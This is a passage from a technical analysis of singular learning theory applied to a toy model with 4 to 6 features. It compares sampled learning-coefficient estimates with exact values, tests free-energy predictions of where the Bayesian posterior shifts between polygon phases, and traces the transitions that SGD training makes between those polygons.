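Chen and colleagues applied the method to all 18 families with n = 5,000, γ = 0.1 and 10,000 steps. They ran ten chains per family and reported the mean and standard deviation over the chains they kept. The table compares their estimates with the exact values. The exact values for the 6-gon, 5⁺-gon and 5-gon are also theirs, and those for the squares come from the volume argument above.

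| Configuration | Exact λ | λ̂ (standard deviation) | Step size η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-gon | 8.5 | 9.03 (0.59) | 0.00005 |
| 5⁺-gon | 8.5 | 9.91 (1.27) | 0.00005 |
| 5-gon | 7 | 7.71 (0.85) | 0.00005 |
| 4⁺⁺-gon | 8.5 | 6.20 (0.99) | 0.00001 |
| 4⁺-gon | 8 | 5.76 (1.53) | 0.00001 |
| 4-gon | 7.5 | 5.30 (0.04) | 0.00001 |
| 4-gon, one minus | 5.5 | 2.99 (0.35) | 0.000005 |
| 4-gon, two minuses | 2 or 4.5 | 1.69 (0.88) | 0.000001 |
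| 4-gon, three minuses | 1 | 1.02 (0.74) | 0.000001 |
| 4-gon, four minuses | 0 | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.0000005 |

The table omits the eight families with both signs, which have estimates between 0.54 and 4.10. They are saddles, so the volume definition does not apply to them.

The estimates for the pentagon and the hexagon are 6% to 17% too high. Two exceed 9, the value for a regular model of this size. The 5⁺-gon and the hexagon have the same λ, but their estimates differ by 0.9. Chance could explain that difference, but it is less likely to explain why the 5⁺-gon's estimate is 1.4 too high. If six to ten chains survived, the standard error of the 5⁺-gon's mean estimate would be about 0.4 or 0.5.

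The estimates for the squares with all vertices on are more than 2 below the exact values. The plain 4-gon has one of the largest errors but the smallest nonzero error bar in the table, because the error bar is a standard deviation, which measures only how much the estimates vary between surviving chains.

Short chains probably explain most of this. Lengthening one of the square's columns slightly while making its bias slightly more negative raises the loss only slowly, because the two changes partly compensate. With nβ = 587, the walk should spread over a distance of about 0.18 in this direction, and at η = 0.00001 it needs roughly 6,700 steps to lose most of its dependence on where it started. A chain of 10,000 steps is not much longer than that, so if the average includes the early steps, the direction contributes about two thirds of the 1/2 that it should. The loss rises similarly slowly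 in most of the square's other directions, and losing a third of their contributions would lower λ̂ from 7.5 to between 5.5 and 6. Lau and colleagues warn that too small a step or too short a chain leads to underestimates.

Estimated differences between squares that share a step size are more accurate. Each plus should add 0.5 to the λ of a square with all its vertices on, and the estimates rise by 0.46 and 0.44. Comparisons between groups are less reliable. The estimate for the 4⁺-gon is almost 2 below the pentagon's, whereas its exact λ is 1 higher. Chen and colleagues report that the order of the estimates agrees with theory, but for the squares this theory was an informal argument that positive biases raise the complexity slightly and large negative ones lower it a lot. That argument holds among the squares but does not rank them against the pentagon. The order matters because a Bayesian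 transition to a polygon with lower loss normally requires λ to rise.

### Negative estimates and discarded chains

λ cannot be negative, but λ̂ is negative whenever the walk's average loss is below the loss at its starting point. In the toy model this happens when the walk slides from one polygon to another with a lower loss. From a square with one minus to a full square, for example, the loss falls by 0.056. Multiplied by 587, this is a drop of about 33, far more than any λ in the table. (Keeping the factor of one half from the probability model would halve this drop.) A chain that spends a tenth of its time at the lower polygon has its estimate reduced by more than 3.

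The pull towards w* is too weak to stop the walk from leaving. With γ = 0.1, the pull alone would let each parameter spread with a standard deviation of about 3.2, more than twice the length of any column in these polygons. The walk can easily escape along flat directions. For example, the bias of an omitted feature can drift from negative to positive without raising the loss, which then starts to fall.

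Chen and colleagues dealt with the problem by hand. They discarded every chain in which more than 5% of the samples had a lower loss than the starting polygon, and for each group of three polygons they chose a step size at which most chains passed. The result was a hundredfold range of step sizes, with the smallest for the squares that have the most vertices off. Small steps keep the walk from escaping, but they also keep it from exploring, so the cure for negative estimates causes underestimates. A stronger pull has a similar drawback. In a direction of curvature h, it reduces the contribution from 1/2 to

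(1/2) · nβh/(nβh + γ)

Choosing settings for each polygon also requires knowing which polygon it is. Chen and colleagues could not know this in advance for a training run, so they used one fixed setting for the whole run and accepted negative estimates at the most degenerate squares.

### What later work found

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports λ̂ for a single trained model under different sampler settings. The estimate changed steadily with the logarithm of γ at every step size tested. The paper concludes that exact comparison with theory is difficult and that comparisons between estimates require the same settings throughout. By this standard, the fixed setting used along training runs is a better basis for comparing polygons than the separately tuned table, even though the table's values look more sensible.

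Step size can also introduce an error that longer chains do not remove. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the SGLD estimate as likely to stay biased no matter how much data there is, and lists the size of the bias as an open problem. For a purely quadratic direction, a finite step inflates the contribution by a factor of 1/(1 − ηnβh/4). At the pentagon's step size and a curvature of 1, the inflation is less than 1%, so it explains little of the excess in the table. The excess may instead arise because the loss stops being quadratic over the distances that the walk covers.

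Better samplers help somewhat. Hitchcock and Hoogland tested five samplers on deep linear networks, constructing parameters with different known values of λ within the same network. The most accurate was a version of SGLD that scales each parameter's step by the size of its recent gradients. This might suit the squares, which have both stiff and soft directions, but it would not stop a walk from sliding to a lower polygon.

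Other proposals change the formula. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) uses the variance of the loss during the walk instead of its mean. If the volume shrinks like ε^λ, this variance is λ/(nβ)², so the estimate does not depend on the loss at the starting point. A plain variance can never be negative, but a walk that moved between two polygons would inflate it. Because the apparent λ changes with β when n is finite, *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) measures the average loss at several values of β, fits a curve, and takes the slope at the value of interest.

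*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) shows how large the effect of finite data can be. The first of its three experiments on how λ̂ scales used polynomials of degree 1 to about 1,000, fitted to 500 data points. A polynomial of degree d has d + 1 coefficients and is a regular model, so λ should be (d + 1)/2. The estimates were lower than this, and they fell further when the inputs were drawn from narrower intervals around zero.

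The shortfall is better explained by finite data than by the restricted interval. Lakkapragada suggests that different coefficients might give the same function on that interval, but this is impossible because two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. With more than 500 coefficients and only 500 data points, some changes to the coefficients leave the training loss exactly the same. High powers also have almost no effect on small inputs. For inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, the term x¹⁰ is at most 0.001. Its coefficient does affect the population loss, but so weakly that it moves almost freely in a walk with nβ of about 80. The estimate falls short of λ, which counts every direction, because the sampler can detect only some of them at a given sample size.

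The second experiment used linear networks that compress 100 inputs into r hidden units, for which the expected λ is 100r − r²/2. The fitted curve had the terms 87.3r − 0.429r², so its shape was right but its coefficients were about 13% too small. In the third experiment, on autoencoders with ReLU units, λ̂ rose almost exactly linearly with the dimension of the data. There are no exact values to compare against for these networks, so the linear trend is evidence that the estimates are consistent with one another, but not that they are accurate.

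Knowing λ exactly in more cases would make such errors easier to detect. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives an algorithm that computes λ exactly for two-parameter models whose loss behaves like a polynomial, and proposes using the results to calibrate samplers. The algorithm does not cover the toy model, which has 18 parameters and a loss whose formula changes from region to region. The squares could still be used to test samplers, because the volume argument gives their exact values of λ and the existing estimates are far from them.

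## Does the Bayesian posterior jump between polygons, and at what sample size?

Singular learning theory combines each polygon's loss and learning coefficient to predict the number of data points at which one polygon overtakes another in posterior probability. For the six-feature model, Chen and colleagues calculated that the hexagon should overtake the pentagon at 601 data points. When they sampled from the posterior, the crossover came between 600 and 700. The existence of a crossover is well supported, but the close match in sample size is weaker evidence than it looks, because the calculation leaves out terms large enough to move the prediction by hundreds of data points.

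### The free energy formula

Watanabe's formula for the free energy of a whole model is

F = nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded remainder

Here w₀ is the best parameter, and the multiplicity m is a whole number that equals 1 unless a power of log ε appears in the volume law that defines λ. Free energy is minus the logarithm of the probability of the data under a model, so statisticians use it to choose between separate models.

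Chen and colleagues use the same formula inside a single model. They treat each phase as a model of its own, which for phase α gives

F_α ≈ nL_α + λ_α log n + c_α

The constant c_α collects everything else, including the prior. The name for the resulting competition between phases of one model is internal model selection.

Now take two phases, α with the higher loss and β with the lower, and write Δ for the value at β minus the value at α. Their free energies are equal when

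nΔL + Δλ log n + Δc = 0

Suppose for the moment that Δc is zero. ΔL is negative, so the first term always favours β. If Δλ is zero or negative, the second term never opposes it, and β is ahead at every n. If Δλ is positive, the second term favours α. It outweighs the first term when n is moderate, but log n grows more slowly than n, so β eventually overtakes. The crossover comes where

n / log n = Δλ / |ΔL|

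For n above about 2.7, the left-hand side increases with n, so there is at most one crossover in that range. The crossover happens at a larger n when the gap in λ is larger, and at a smaller n when the gap in loss is larger.

The hexagon's loss is 0.02055 lower than the pentagon's, so each extra data point multiplies the hexagon's posterior weight relative to the pentagon's by exp(0.02055), an increase of about 2%. Its learning coefficient is 1.5 higher, so each doubling of n also divides that relative weight by 2^1.5, or about 2.8. Between 50 and 100 data points, the two effects roughly cancel, because the lower loss multiplies the relative weight by about 2.8. Between 500 and 1,000, the lower loss multiplies it by about 29,000, while the higher learning coefficient still divides it by about 2.8.

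The prior can also delay a phase with lower loss, even when there is no gap in λ. The 5⁺-gon and the hexagon both have λ = 8.5, and the hexagon has the lower loss. But the hexagon's longer columns and larger biases put it where the prior density is lower, which adds 2.75 to Δc. The equation then gives a crossover at n = 202.

### From the pentagon to the hexagon

The losses and learning coefficients of these two polygons are exact, but Chen and colleagues estimate the constant from the prior alone. Their normal prior has a density proportional to exp(−‖w‖²/2), so a critical point far from the origin pays a penalty of ‖w‖²/2. This is 3.62417 for the pentagon and 6.37767 for the hexagon. The inputs are therefore

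- ΔL = 0.04819 − 0.06874 = −0.02055
- Δλ = 8.5 − 7 = 1.5
- Δc = 6.37767 − 3.62417 = 2.7535

The crossover is at n = 601, where the loss term (−12.35), the complexity term (9.60) and the constant (2.75) add up to zero. Without the constant, it would be at about n = 445.

The formula also predicts how quickly the probability shifts. The table shows how the probability divides among the three phases whose λ is known exactly, ignoring all others.

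| n | 5-gon | 5⁺-gon | 6-gon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 97% | 0.2% | 3% |
| 500 | 86% | 0.2% | 14% |
| 600 | 50% | 0.2% | 49% |
| 700 | 14% | 0.1% | 86% |
| 800 | 2.5% | 0.03% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 0.002% | 99.9% |

The "jump" is thus a gradual shift of the posterior between polygons over a few hundred data points. It is sharp only relative to a large n.

The 5⁺-gon never has the largest share of the posterior. Its loss is only 0.00694 lower than the pentagon's and its λ is 1.5 higher, so it doesn't overtake the pentagon until about n = 1,600, long after the hexagon has overtaken both.

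### What the constant leaves out

Chen and colleagues say that the constant terms are not well understood, and they assume that the prior makes the leading contribution. They estimate that the constant generally matters about ten times less than Δλ in the range of interest. It matters more for this transition, where dividing the equation by log n gives a constant term of 2.75/6.4, or 0.43, compared with a Δλ of 1.5. The constant accounts for 156 of the predicted 601 data points. Near the crossover, each unit of Δc moves the prediction by about 55 data points.

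For the pentagon and the hexagon, the rest of the constant is within reach, because the loss around both is smooth. Laplace's method approximates the integral of exp(−nL) near a minimum by treating the loss as quadratic. Each direction with second derivative h contributes a factor of

√(2π/(nh))

With m such directions, the negative logarithm of the product is (m/2) log n − (m/2) log 2π + ½ log(h₁h₂…hₘ). The first term is λ log n, with λ = m/2, and the other two are part of the constant. Applying this to the closed formula for the loss gives the following contributions to Δc. Positive values favour the pentagon.

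| Source | Contribution to Δc |
|---|---|
| Prior density at the critical point | +2.75 |
| Powers of 2π | −2.76 |
| Second derivatives of the loss | −3.23 |
| Volume of the pentagon's free directions | −1.51 |
| Number of relabelled copies | +0.18 |
| Length of the circle of rotations | −0.21 |

The published calculation includes only the first row. The hexagon has 17 curved directions and the pentagon 14, so the powers of 2π contribute −1.5 log 2π, which almost exactly cancels the first row.

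The second derivatives matter even more. The hexagon has three more curved directions than the pentagon, and they curve only slightly. The ratio of the hexagon's product of second derivatives to the pentagon's is as if each extra direction had h of about 0.12. The posterior can spread far in such directions, which raises the hexagon's weight.

In the pentagon, the three parameters of the omitted feature can vary freely only within limits. The prior-weighted volume of this region is about 0.22, but the formula in effect sets it to 1, which overstates the pentagon's weight.

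Relabelling the features produces further copies of each polygon. Six labelled columns can be arranged around a hexagon in 120 different orders, counting rotations as the same. A pentagon can omit any of the six features and arrange the other five in 24 orders, which makes 144 copies. Each copy is a circle of rotations in parameter space, and the hexagon's circle is 24% longer because it has more columns and they are longer. The pentagon's extra copies nearly offset this, so the total length of the circles is almost the same for both polygons.

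The total is about −4.8, compared with the published +2.75. With this constant, the formula would put the crossover at n = 112, but that is not a better prediction, because the quadratic approximation to the loss is poor with so few data points. For instance, the posterior density doesn't drop sharply at the edge of the free region. At n = 600, the pentagon's sixth column can reach a length of 0.4, past its strict limit of 0.24, and lose only 37% of its posterior density even in the worst direction, straight towards a vertex. The usable volume at that n is roughly three times the strictly flat volume, which raises the constant by a little over 1. The constant is still negative, so the neglected terms are too large to leave the crossover at 601.

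### A missing factor of one half

The scale of n is also in doubt, because the probability model has a factor of one half that the loss L lacks. Chen and colleagues say they sampled from the posterior with this model as the likelihood. If the sampler did include this factor, the formula should use half of each loss. ΔL would then be −0.010275, and the predicted crossover would move from 601 to about 1,317. Without the constant, it would be about 1,010.

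The sampled crossover, between sample sizes of 600 and 700, fits the formula without the half. The obvious explanation is that the code also left out the half, but the paper does not settle this.

Cook's (2025) blog post *Phase transitions in Stochastic Gradient Descent, from a High-dimensional Data Visualisation Perspective* grew out of a talk by Susan Wei, one of the paper's authors. Its code for generating the six-feature data also adds Gaussian noise to the targets, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in the examples. The paper describes no such noise. A likelihood that assumed noise of this size is possible in principle, but it would multiply each squared error by 200 and put the crossover at about three data points, so the posterior experiment cannot have used it.

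### Sampling the posterior

To test the prediction, Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior using Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk through parameter space that, in the long run, spends time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. They used the No-U-Turn sampler (NUTS), which proposes each move by simulating a particle moving over the posterior landscape and stopping when its path begins to double back.

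They generated ten datasets for each sample size. For each dataset, they ran six chains from random starting points, discarded the first 500 steps of each chain, and kept every tenth of the next 5,000, which left 3,000 samples per dataset.

They then sorted each sample into a phase by counting its positive biases and the columns whose tips are corners of the convex hull, the smallest convex polygon containing all six tips. A sample with five corners counts as a 5-gon if it has no positive bias and as a 5⁺-gon if it has one. They put samples that match none of the listed phases in a group called "other".

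The convex hull is a crude guide to shape, because almost any six columns in the plane have a hull with between three and six corners, however irregular. Cook shows this with animations of the six-dimensional data projected onto changing planes. The outline passes through many uneven polygons, and the regular ones are special cases. Counting corners therefore cannot show on its own that the posterior concentrates near the regular polygons.

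Chen and colleagues checked this with t-SNE, a method that draws high-dimensional points on a page so that similar points lie close together. They designed a distance measure that ignores rotations of the columns and adjusts for their labelling, and inspected several samples from each cluster. At n = 1,000 the largest cluster consisted of hexagons with biases near the predicted value, and a smaller one consisted of pentagons. The distance also counts how many biases differ in sign, so the measure itself accounts for part of the separation between 5-gons and 5⁺-gons in the plot. It does not determine the shapes of the polygons, which are what needed confirming.

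Most posterior samples were pentagons at n = 500 and hexagons at n = 700, and the average shares over the ten datasets crossed between n = 600 and n = 700. For n above 400, inspection of the clusters showed that samples lay close to known critical points and that few fell into the "other" category.

This is good evidence for the qualitative theory. The samples show that a solution with higher loss can have more total probability because it occupies more volume, and that it loses this advantage as data accumulate. The hexagon has the lower loss throughout, so loss alone would put it ahead at every n, and nothing in the sampling procedure favours pentagons at small n.

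### Chance differences between datasets

The formula predicts the position of the crossover better than it predicts the shares at n = 1,000. According to the table above, a run of 3,000 samples should contain about two pentagons and almost certainly no 5⁺-gons. But the t-SNE plot for one such run shows a distinct cluster of pentagons and a few 5⁺-gons. The diagnostic plots also show every chain visiting phases other than the hexagon.

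One likely reason is that the posterior depends on the training loss Lₙ, whereas the prediction uses the population loss L. The two differ by chance, which matters here because a pentagon's loss comes mostly from a single feature. Each input on which the omitted feature is active with value μ adds μ² to the total squared error. At n = 600 these additions sum to 33 on average, with a standard deviation of 4.3 between datasets. The sum enters the free energy directly (or halved, if the likelihood contains the ½). A deviation of 4.3 is larger than the published Δc and has as much effect near the crossover as more than 200 data points.

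Such deviations favour the pentagon more often than they harm it. A pentagon can omit any one of six features, and in any dataset some features have smaller sums than others. The posterior gives most of the pentagon's weight to the copies that omit the feature with the smallest sum. The hexagon represents all six features, so it gains no similar advantage. The pentagon therefore stays competitive up to larger sample sizes than the population loss implies. Averaging over ten datasets does not remove the effect, because it has the same sign in most of them.

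We can combine these corrections into a rough estimate by using the full Laplace constant, allowing for the soft edges of the free region, and assuming the pentagon omits whichever feature adds least to the loss when left out. The crossover is then at around n = 400 if the sampler omitted the factor of one half, and around n = 600 if it included it. Either figure could be wrong by a hundred or more, mainly because the loss along the hexagon's soft directions is not quite quadratic over the relevant distances.

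The estimate suggests, though not conclusively, that the sampler used the likelihood as stated. If so, the prediction of 601 matched the experiment because two errors happened to cancel. Leaving out the half made the prediction too early, and leaving out most of the constant made it too late. Rerunning the sampler with and without the half would settle the matter, since the value of n at the crossover should change by a factor of about two. Neubauer and Assis report reproducing the paper's results before extending them to less sparse data, but their extension tracks the loss and λ̂ during training and does not address this question.

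### Four and five features

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with smaller versions of the model. With four features, only the square reconstructs every input perfectly. They conclude from the theory that the square should dominate at every sample size, and they found that it did.

The prediction is slightly too strong. A phase with zero loss must eventually have the lowest free energy as n grows, but at small n a phase with higher loss can have a lower one. A square with one vertex switched off has a loss of 1/12, and its learning coefficients in the paper are 1 lower than the full square's. It also lies closer to the origin, which lowers the constant term in its free energy by 0.5. With these figures, the full square should have the lower free energy from about n = 54.

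The experiment could hardly have revealed such a change, because with four features Chen and colleagues sorted samples only by the number of corners, and a switched-off vertex still counts as a corner if its column is long enough. They had a good reason to ignore the biases. All four are zero in the perfect square, so the slightest disturbance makes some positive, and counting signs would split one phase into several.

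With five features, the square has a loss of 0.06667 and the pentagon 0.01583. The pentagon overtakes the square in both the theory and the samples. The 4⁺-gon never dominates in either, although its loss of 0.05667 is lower than the plain square's. The formula accounts for this in the same way as for the 5⁺-gon. The 4⁺-gon's λ is higher than the square's by 1, so it would overtake the square only at about n = 650, and the pentagon is ahead of both by then.

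The position of this crossover is a weaker test of the theory than the six-feature one, because the square's λ is uncertain. The paper gives a range of 4 to 5.5, the same as for four features. The predicted crossover is at about n = 383 for λ = 4 and n = 186 for λ = 5.5. The volume definition gives λ = 6.5 for this square, which lowers the prediction to about n = 74. With a range this wide, the theory can be right about which phase wins, but the sample size at the crossover does little to confirm it.

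### Where the comparison fails

For six features, Chen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the results between n = 100 and n = 400. The posterior is more spread out there, so more samples lie far from any critical point or close to the border between two regions, where the sorting is unreliable. Squares with switched-off vertices also begin to account for a noticeable share of the samples, and uncatalogued critical points may too.

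Plain squares are also hard to recognise in the six-feature experiment, because its sorting rule counts positive biases. The rule may therefore classify a sample near a square as a 4⁺-gon, a 4⁺⁺-gon or "other". Chen and colleagues changed the rule to deal with this for four and five features, but not for six.

The theoretical curves are no more reliable in this range. For the squares they use the sampled estimates λ̂, which are more than 2 below the values from the volume definition. With the estimate of 5.30 for the plain square, the pentagon overtakes it at about n = 262. But the exact value is 7.5, which gives the square both the higher loss and the higher λ, and puts the pentagon ahead from about n = 10. Any resemblance between the theoretical and sampled shares of squares below n = 400 is therefore poor evidence for the formula.

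The theory should be more accurate at large n, but the sampling becomes unreliable. The posterior concentrates so tightly around each phase that a chain rarely crosses the improbable parameters in between. Chen and colleagues checked for poor mixing by plotting the loss and phase of every sample in order. A chain that stays in one phase while others visit several has not mixed, so its samples reflect its starting point rather than the posterior probabilities.

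At n = 1,000 all six chains moved between phases. At n = 4,000 most of them began in the 5⁺-gon and rarely left, and only one of these reached the hexagon. Another stayed within a very narrow range of loss for many steps. The proportion of hexagon samples depended mostly on how many chains started in the hexagon. The free energy formula implies that the hexagon should have more than 10²⁰ times the posterior weight of the 5⁺-gon at this sample size, so the chains were far from the correct proportions.

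## Which polygons does SGD pass through?

In the six-feature model, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves from one square to another with lower loss, and sometimes on to a pentagon. Chen and colleagues saw no run move from a pentagon to the hexagon, although the posterior favours the hexagon at the sample size they trained on. The closed formula for the loss explains most of these moves, because it shows which polygons have a direction in which the loss decreases.

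### The two experiments

In the first experiment, Chen and colleagues drew a training set of 1,000 inputs and a test set of 5,000. They started each run at a 4-gon with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01. They then trained for 4,500 epochs (passes through the training set), or 225,000 steps, with a batch size of 20 and a learning rate of 0.005. They recorded the training loss, the test loss and the population loss, which they calculated from the closed formula. They estimated the learning coefficient every 30 epochs.

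They chose these starting points so that runs would soon come near critical points with high loss, which makes transitions easier to observe. Here "4-gon" must include squares with switched-off vertices, because some runs first plateau at a loss above 0.2, and training from a plain square, whose loss is 0.111, would not climb that far. The paper does not specify how often runs started from each variant.

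Most runs never moved from one recognisable polygon to another. The appendix shows seven runs and describes them as all those with a transition among 30 random seeds. The main text shows one more, which may or may not come from the same 30, so either 22 or 23 of the 30 runs made no transition. The transitions are real, but their frequency has no clear meaning because it depends on a mixture of starting points that the paper does not report.

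In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues chose starting points less selectively. They took 400 samples from the posterior at n = 100, where it is still widely spread, and trained from each for 5,000 epochs on a dataset of 1,000 inputs. The runs spent most of their time on plateaus at the losses of the polygons in the paper's list. This is better evidence that these polygons matter for training, because the runs were not deliberately started near them.

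Loss alone can't always identify a polygon. A plus in a polygon's label changes the loss by only 0.0069. With 1,000 inputs, chance shifts the training loss of a pentagon by about 0.0055, so only the population loss can separate such close levels. Even with the population loss, critical points missing from the list could be mistaken for listed ones. For example, the triangle with three positive biases has a loss of about 0.146, close to the 0.153 of the 4⁺⁺⁻-gon. The first experiment avoids this problem because its plots also show the columns and biases.

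### One run, from a square to a pentagon

The run in the main text starts near the 4⁺⁺⁻-gon, then moves to the 4⁺-gon and on to the 5-gon. We can reconstruct what each feature does from the known values for these polygons.

| | 4⁺⁺⁻-gon | 4⁺-gon | 5-gon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features represented | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Length of their columns | 1 | 1 | 1.170 |
| Their biases | 0 | 0 | −0.282 |
| Omitted features with a bias of 1/12 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
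| Features whose output is always zero | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Population loss | 0.153 | 0.104 | 0.069 |
| λ̂, from the separately tuned estimates | 4.10 | 5.76 | 7.71 |

On the first plateau, three columns point to three corners of a square, and the fourth corner belongs to the switched-off feature. The other two features have no column, only their positive biases.

In the first transition, one of the two omitted features with a positive bias grows a column into the fourth corner. The switched-off feature cannot recover, because its output is zero for every input, so every batch gives its bias a gradient of exactly zero. As the new column grows, that feature's bias falls from 1/12 to zero. Its contribution to H, the rescaled loss, falls from 7/8 to 0, which lowers L by 7/144, or 0.0486.

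This takes a long time to begin because the 4⁺⁺⁻-gon is a saddle, and a descent direction appears only when the columns no longer sum to zero. If the switched-off column is slightly shorter than the others, the omitted feature's column starts to grow towards the switched-off column's corner. The omitted feature's output then begins to respond when the switched-off feature is active, and training shortens the switched-off column further to reduce this response. This increases the imbalance, so the omitted feature's column grows faster.

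Near the saddle, this feedback makes a displacement grow almost exponentially, by a factor of e (about 2.7) roughly every 500 epochs, given the curvature of the loss and the stated learning rate. A displacement of 0.01 would take a little over 2,000 epochs to grow to the length of a whole column, though chance imbalances in the training data would shorten this. The 4,500 epochs were therefore enough for most runs to leave such a saddle, and the runs that never moved had probably started near minima.

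In the second transition, the remaining feature with a positive bias grows a column too. The four existing columns turn to make room, which shrinks the angles between neighbours from 90 to 72 degrees. Since neighbours now interfere, all five biases become negative, and the columns lengthen to compensate. The fifth feature no longer adds 7/8 to H, but the five features together now add 0.237, so L falls by 0.035 instead of 0.049. The output of the sixth feature, which was switched off at the start, is still always zero.

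### All the observed transitions

Chen and colleagues list eight transitions, which form four chains:

- 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁻
- 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁻⁻
- 4⁺⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻ → 4
- 4⁺⁺⁻ → 4⁺ → 5 → 5⁺

Some text copies of the paper are missing a minus sign in the first chain, so it appears to start at the 4⁺⁺⁻⁻-gon. The first step would then raise the loss from 0.208 to 0.215. With three minuses, the loss falls from 0.264 to 0.215, as it should.

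The next table gives the change in loss for each transition, the estimates of λ from separately tuned sampling, and how many times the transition occurs in the eight pictured runs.

| Transition | Population loss | λ̂ | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁻⁻ | 0.271 → 0.222 | 1.62 → 1.69 | 1 |
| 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻⁻ | 0.264 → 0.215 | 1.90 → 2.10 | 1 |
| 4⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁻ | 0.215 → 0.167 | 2.10 → 2.99 | 1 |
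| 4⁺⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻ | 0.208 → 0.160 | 2.60 → 3.39 | 1 |
| 4⁺⁻ → 4 | 0.160 → 0.111 | 3.39 → 5.30 | 2 |
| 4⁺⁺⁻ → 4⁺ | 0.153 → 0.104 | 4.10 → 5.76 | 1 |
| 4⁺ → 5 | 0.104 → 0.069 | 5.76 → 7.71 | 4 |
| 5 → 5⁺ | 0.069 → 0.062 | 7.71 → 9.91 | 0 |

There is little evidence for most rows, since only two transitions occur more than once in the pictured runs. The last transition listed does not occur in any of them, so it presumably comes from the second experiment, for which the paper gives no counts.

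Each of the six transitions between squares removes one plus and one minus and lowers the loss by exactly 7/144. This happens because, as described above, an omitted feature with a positive bias replaces a switched-off vertex. Each replacement requires one plus and one minus, so the transitions stop when either sign runs out.

This rule explains where the chains lead. A square that starts with at least as many minuses as pluses loses all its pluses and ends at the 4-gon, the 4⁻-gon or the 4⁻⁻-gon. These are the flat-bottomed minima, where the remaining omitted or switched-off features get no gradient to bring them back. A square with more pluses than minuses keeps a feature with a positive bias, which can still become a fifth vertex. The rule also explains why runs skip polygons whose losses lie in between. The plain square, for instance, has a loss between those of the 4⁺⁺⁻-gon and the 4⁺-gon,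 but nothing makes a run stop there as it moves from one to the other.

The move from the 4⁺-gon to the pentagon is harder to explain, because the 4⁺-gon is a minimum of the population loss. Adding a short sixth column raises the loss slightly, and the loss starts to fall only once the column is longer. A rough calculation along one path gives a barrier of at most about 0.002. The barrier is low because the growing column improves the reconstruction of its own feature by almost as much as it worsens interference.

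In a training sample of 1,000 inputs, each feature is active about 167 times, give or take 12. If the omitted feature happens to be more common than the others, reconstructing it better lowers the training loss more, and the barrier may disappear from that loss. This is probably how the four pictured runs got past it. It would also explain why other runs could remain at the same polygon, but checking this would require the individual datasets.

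SGD can move from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon only from certain pentagons. If the sixth feature has a zero column and a negative bias, its output is zero for every input, and no batch can change its bias. A run that makes this transition must therefore come near the pentagon while the sixth output still responds to some inputs, for example because its column is still fairly long.

### The opposing staircases

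Chen and colleagues plotted the loss and λ̂ over each run. The loss falls in steps, and λ̂ rises in steps at the same times, a pattern they call "opposing staircases". They interpret this as a kind of Occam's razor in SGD, which at first favors simple solutions despite their high loss, and later favors complex solutions because their loss is low.

The pattern is clear in the estimates, but almost any route SGD took through these polygons would produce it. The 18 polygons form 153 pairs, and in all but two of them the polygon with the lower loss has the higher separately tuned λ̂. The exceptions are 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ with 4⁻⁻, and 5⁺ with 6. Even a run that jumped to a random polygon of lower loss would nearly always produce opposing staircases. Since gradient descent tends to lower the loss, the staircases are evidence about how loss and λ̂ are related across the polygons, but not evidence that SGD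 prefers simple solutions early in training.

The sampling method also links λ̂ to the loss, because λ̂ falls when the random walk moves to a polygon with lower loss. Squares early in a chain have the most ways to reach a lower loss, which partly explains their low or negative λ̂. Chen and colleagues used the same sampler settings throughout every run (500 steps of size 0.001 with a pull of γ = 1), and argue that the order of the estimates is still correct.

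The exact values support the pattern less well. Six of the eight transitions start at saddles, which have no exact λ. The other two have an exact λ at both ends. It rises from 7 to 8.5 between the 5-gon and the 5⁺-gon, but falls from 8 to 7 between the 4⁺-gon and the 5-gon, which is the second step of the run in the main text. The estimate λ̂ rises at that step. The fall in exact λ matters for the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, because a fall in both loss and λ removes the usual reason for a Bayesian transition.

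The plots are also too coarse to show whether λ̂ or the loss changes first, because Chen and colleagues smoothed λ̂ over six consecutive measurements, which span about 150 epochs. A change in λ̂ shortly before the loss drops could be useful as a warning, but smoothing on this scale could hide such a change or create a false one.

### Where the runs end

The posterior and SGD differ most at the end of training. At n = 1,000, the free energy formula gives the hexagon 99.9% of the posterior probability, and hexagons formed the largest group in the samples. But none of the eight pictured SGD runs, which used datasets of the same size, ends at a hexagon.

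| Last polygon named for the run | Runs | Population loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 4 | 0.069 |
| 4-gon | 2 | 0.111 |
| 4⁻-gon | 1 | 0.167 |
| 4⁻⁻-gon | 1 | 0.222 |
| 6-gon | 0 | 0.048 |

The published formula gives the hexagon more than 10¹⁵ times the posterior weight of the plain square at this sample size, even with the low estimate of the square's λ. Yet two of the eight SGD runs ended at the plain square, and two others ended at squares with higher losses.

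More training on the same data would probably not have helped. The runs had already gone through their 1,000 inputs 4,500 times. Repeating them gives SGD more steps but does not increase n. When the sixth feature's column is short and its bias is clearly negative, its output is zero for every input, and its column does not affect the other outputs. Its three parameters then get no gradient from any batch, so SGD with this loss cannot turn it into a sixth vertex however long training lasts. Chen and colleagues say that the transition from the 5-gon to the 6-gon may occur in training with a low probability per step, but this is too optimistic for most pentagons.

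In a 5⁺-gon, by contrast, the sixth output is positive and gets a gradient. But the 5⁺-gon is a minimum of the population loss, so a run would have to climb out of it to reach the hexagon. The list of observed transitions doesn't include this one.

The posterior needs no downhill path between regions. SGD does, so the polygon it ends at depends heavily on where it starts.

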